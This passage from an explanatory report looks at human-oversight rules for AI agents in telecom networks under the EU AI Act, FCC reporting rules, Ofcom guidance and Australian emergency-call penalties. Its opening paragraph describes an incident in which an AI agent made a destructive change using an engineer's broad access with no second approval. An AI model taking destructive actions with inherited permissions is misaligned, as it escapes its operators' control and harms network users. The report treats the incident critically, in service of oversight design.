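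The two accounts differ mostly over what to call the cause. If Amazon is right about the permissions, the agent could make a destructive change because it had the engineer's access and nobody else had to approve the change. An agent with its own, narrower permissions would have been safer whichever account is correct. The incident was far smaller than the three telecom outages, so it is weak evidence of how often agents cause serious outages.

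### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to imposing a general legal duty of human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice faults, disregard or reverse outputs, and stop the systems safely. These people must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A company that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

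The Act doesn't require a person to approve every decision. Oversight has to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting, so approval might be appropriate for one task and monitoring for another. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the Act has no equivalent rule for changes to a telephone network.

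A telecom system can be high-risk if its maker intends it as a "safety component" in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, which includes public telecom networks. The Act's 2024 text describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people's health and safety, but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. One of its examples is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. A component used only for cybersecurity doesn't count.

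Under that description, a chatbot that answers questions about standards is clearly not a safety component, and an agent that retunes busy cells to speed up downloads probably isn't one either. An agent that watches for failing emergency calls and reroutes them is much more likely to qualify. An agent that makes ordinary changes to the core network is the hardest case, because it could cut off emergency calls if it went wrong, but its purpose is to run the network rather than to protect anyone. An operator would need legal advice about such an agent, and could sensibly design it to meet Article 14 whatever the advice.

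These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category of system. Until then, an operator in the EU has no duty under Article 14 to provide human oversight of a network agent, although it is still responsible for its network under telecom law.

### Telecom rules in the US, UK and Australia

US rules concentrate on reporting. As the FCC explains in its AT&T report, a mobile operator must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects 900,000 user-minutes of telephone service, equivalent to 30,000 customers losing service for half an hour. If an outage of that length could affect a 911 centre, the operator must report it whatever its size. The operator has 120 minutes after discovering the outage to notify the FCC, 72 hours to file an initial report and 30 days to file a final one. It must also tell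 affected 911 centres as soon as possible.

The FCC recommends approval and testing but generally leaves them to the operator. After the AT&T outage, it issued *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement* (2024), a notice reminding companies of industry practices, most of them about a decade old. These include testing changes in a laboratory, checking the results after installation and having a written plan for undoing them. According to the notice, missing peer reviews or management approvals contributed to recent outages, but it doesn't give the share of outages with that cause. Most of the practices are worded as things companies "should" do, and one is only to "consider" laboratory tests.

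UK law defines operators' duty by the result, requiring them to take all necessary measures to keep emergency calls available. Under the guidance described earlier, Ofcom considers whether they have tested their changes and their ways of reversing them. In 2024, Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million for being badly prepared for a 2023 failure of the 999 service, in which nearly 14,000 call attempts failed.

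Australia has the most direct penalties for failed emergency calls. In July 2026, its telecom regulator took Optus's mobile business to court over the September outage, alleging 1,005 breaches of duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to the right place (ACMA, 2026). The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per breach, or about A$251 million if the court finds every breach proved and imposes the maximum for each. Optus companies had already paid more than A$12 million in penalties after an outage in November 2023. Both duties concern whether the call gets through, so an operator can face a penalty even if human reviewers approved the change that caused the failure.

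In March 2025, the Australian government set up an office called the Triple Zero Custodian to oversee the emergency-call system, and a law in force since 31 October 2025 gave it legal powers. The regulator can now order an operator to hand over information or change its procedures, and an operator that ignores an order faces penalties of up to A$30 million per breach. The Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero service outage* (2025) reports that one of the first orders required Optus to explain how it tests for outages before changing its systems. In November 2025, the department was still considering whether to require network tests before upgrades.

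None of these rules sets a confidence score or an error rate at which an automated system must defer to a person. The numbers they contain are thresholds for reporting outages and limits on penalties. An operator that uses a language model must therefore choose its own threshold for deferral, and keep the evidence for that choice in case a regulator asks for it after an outage.
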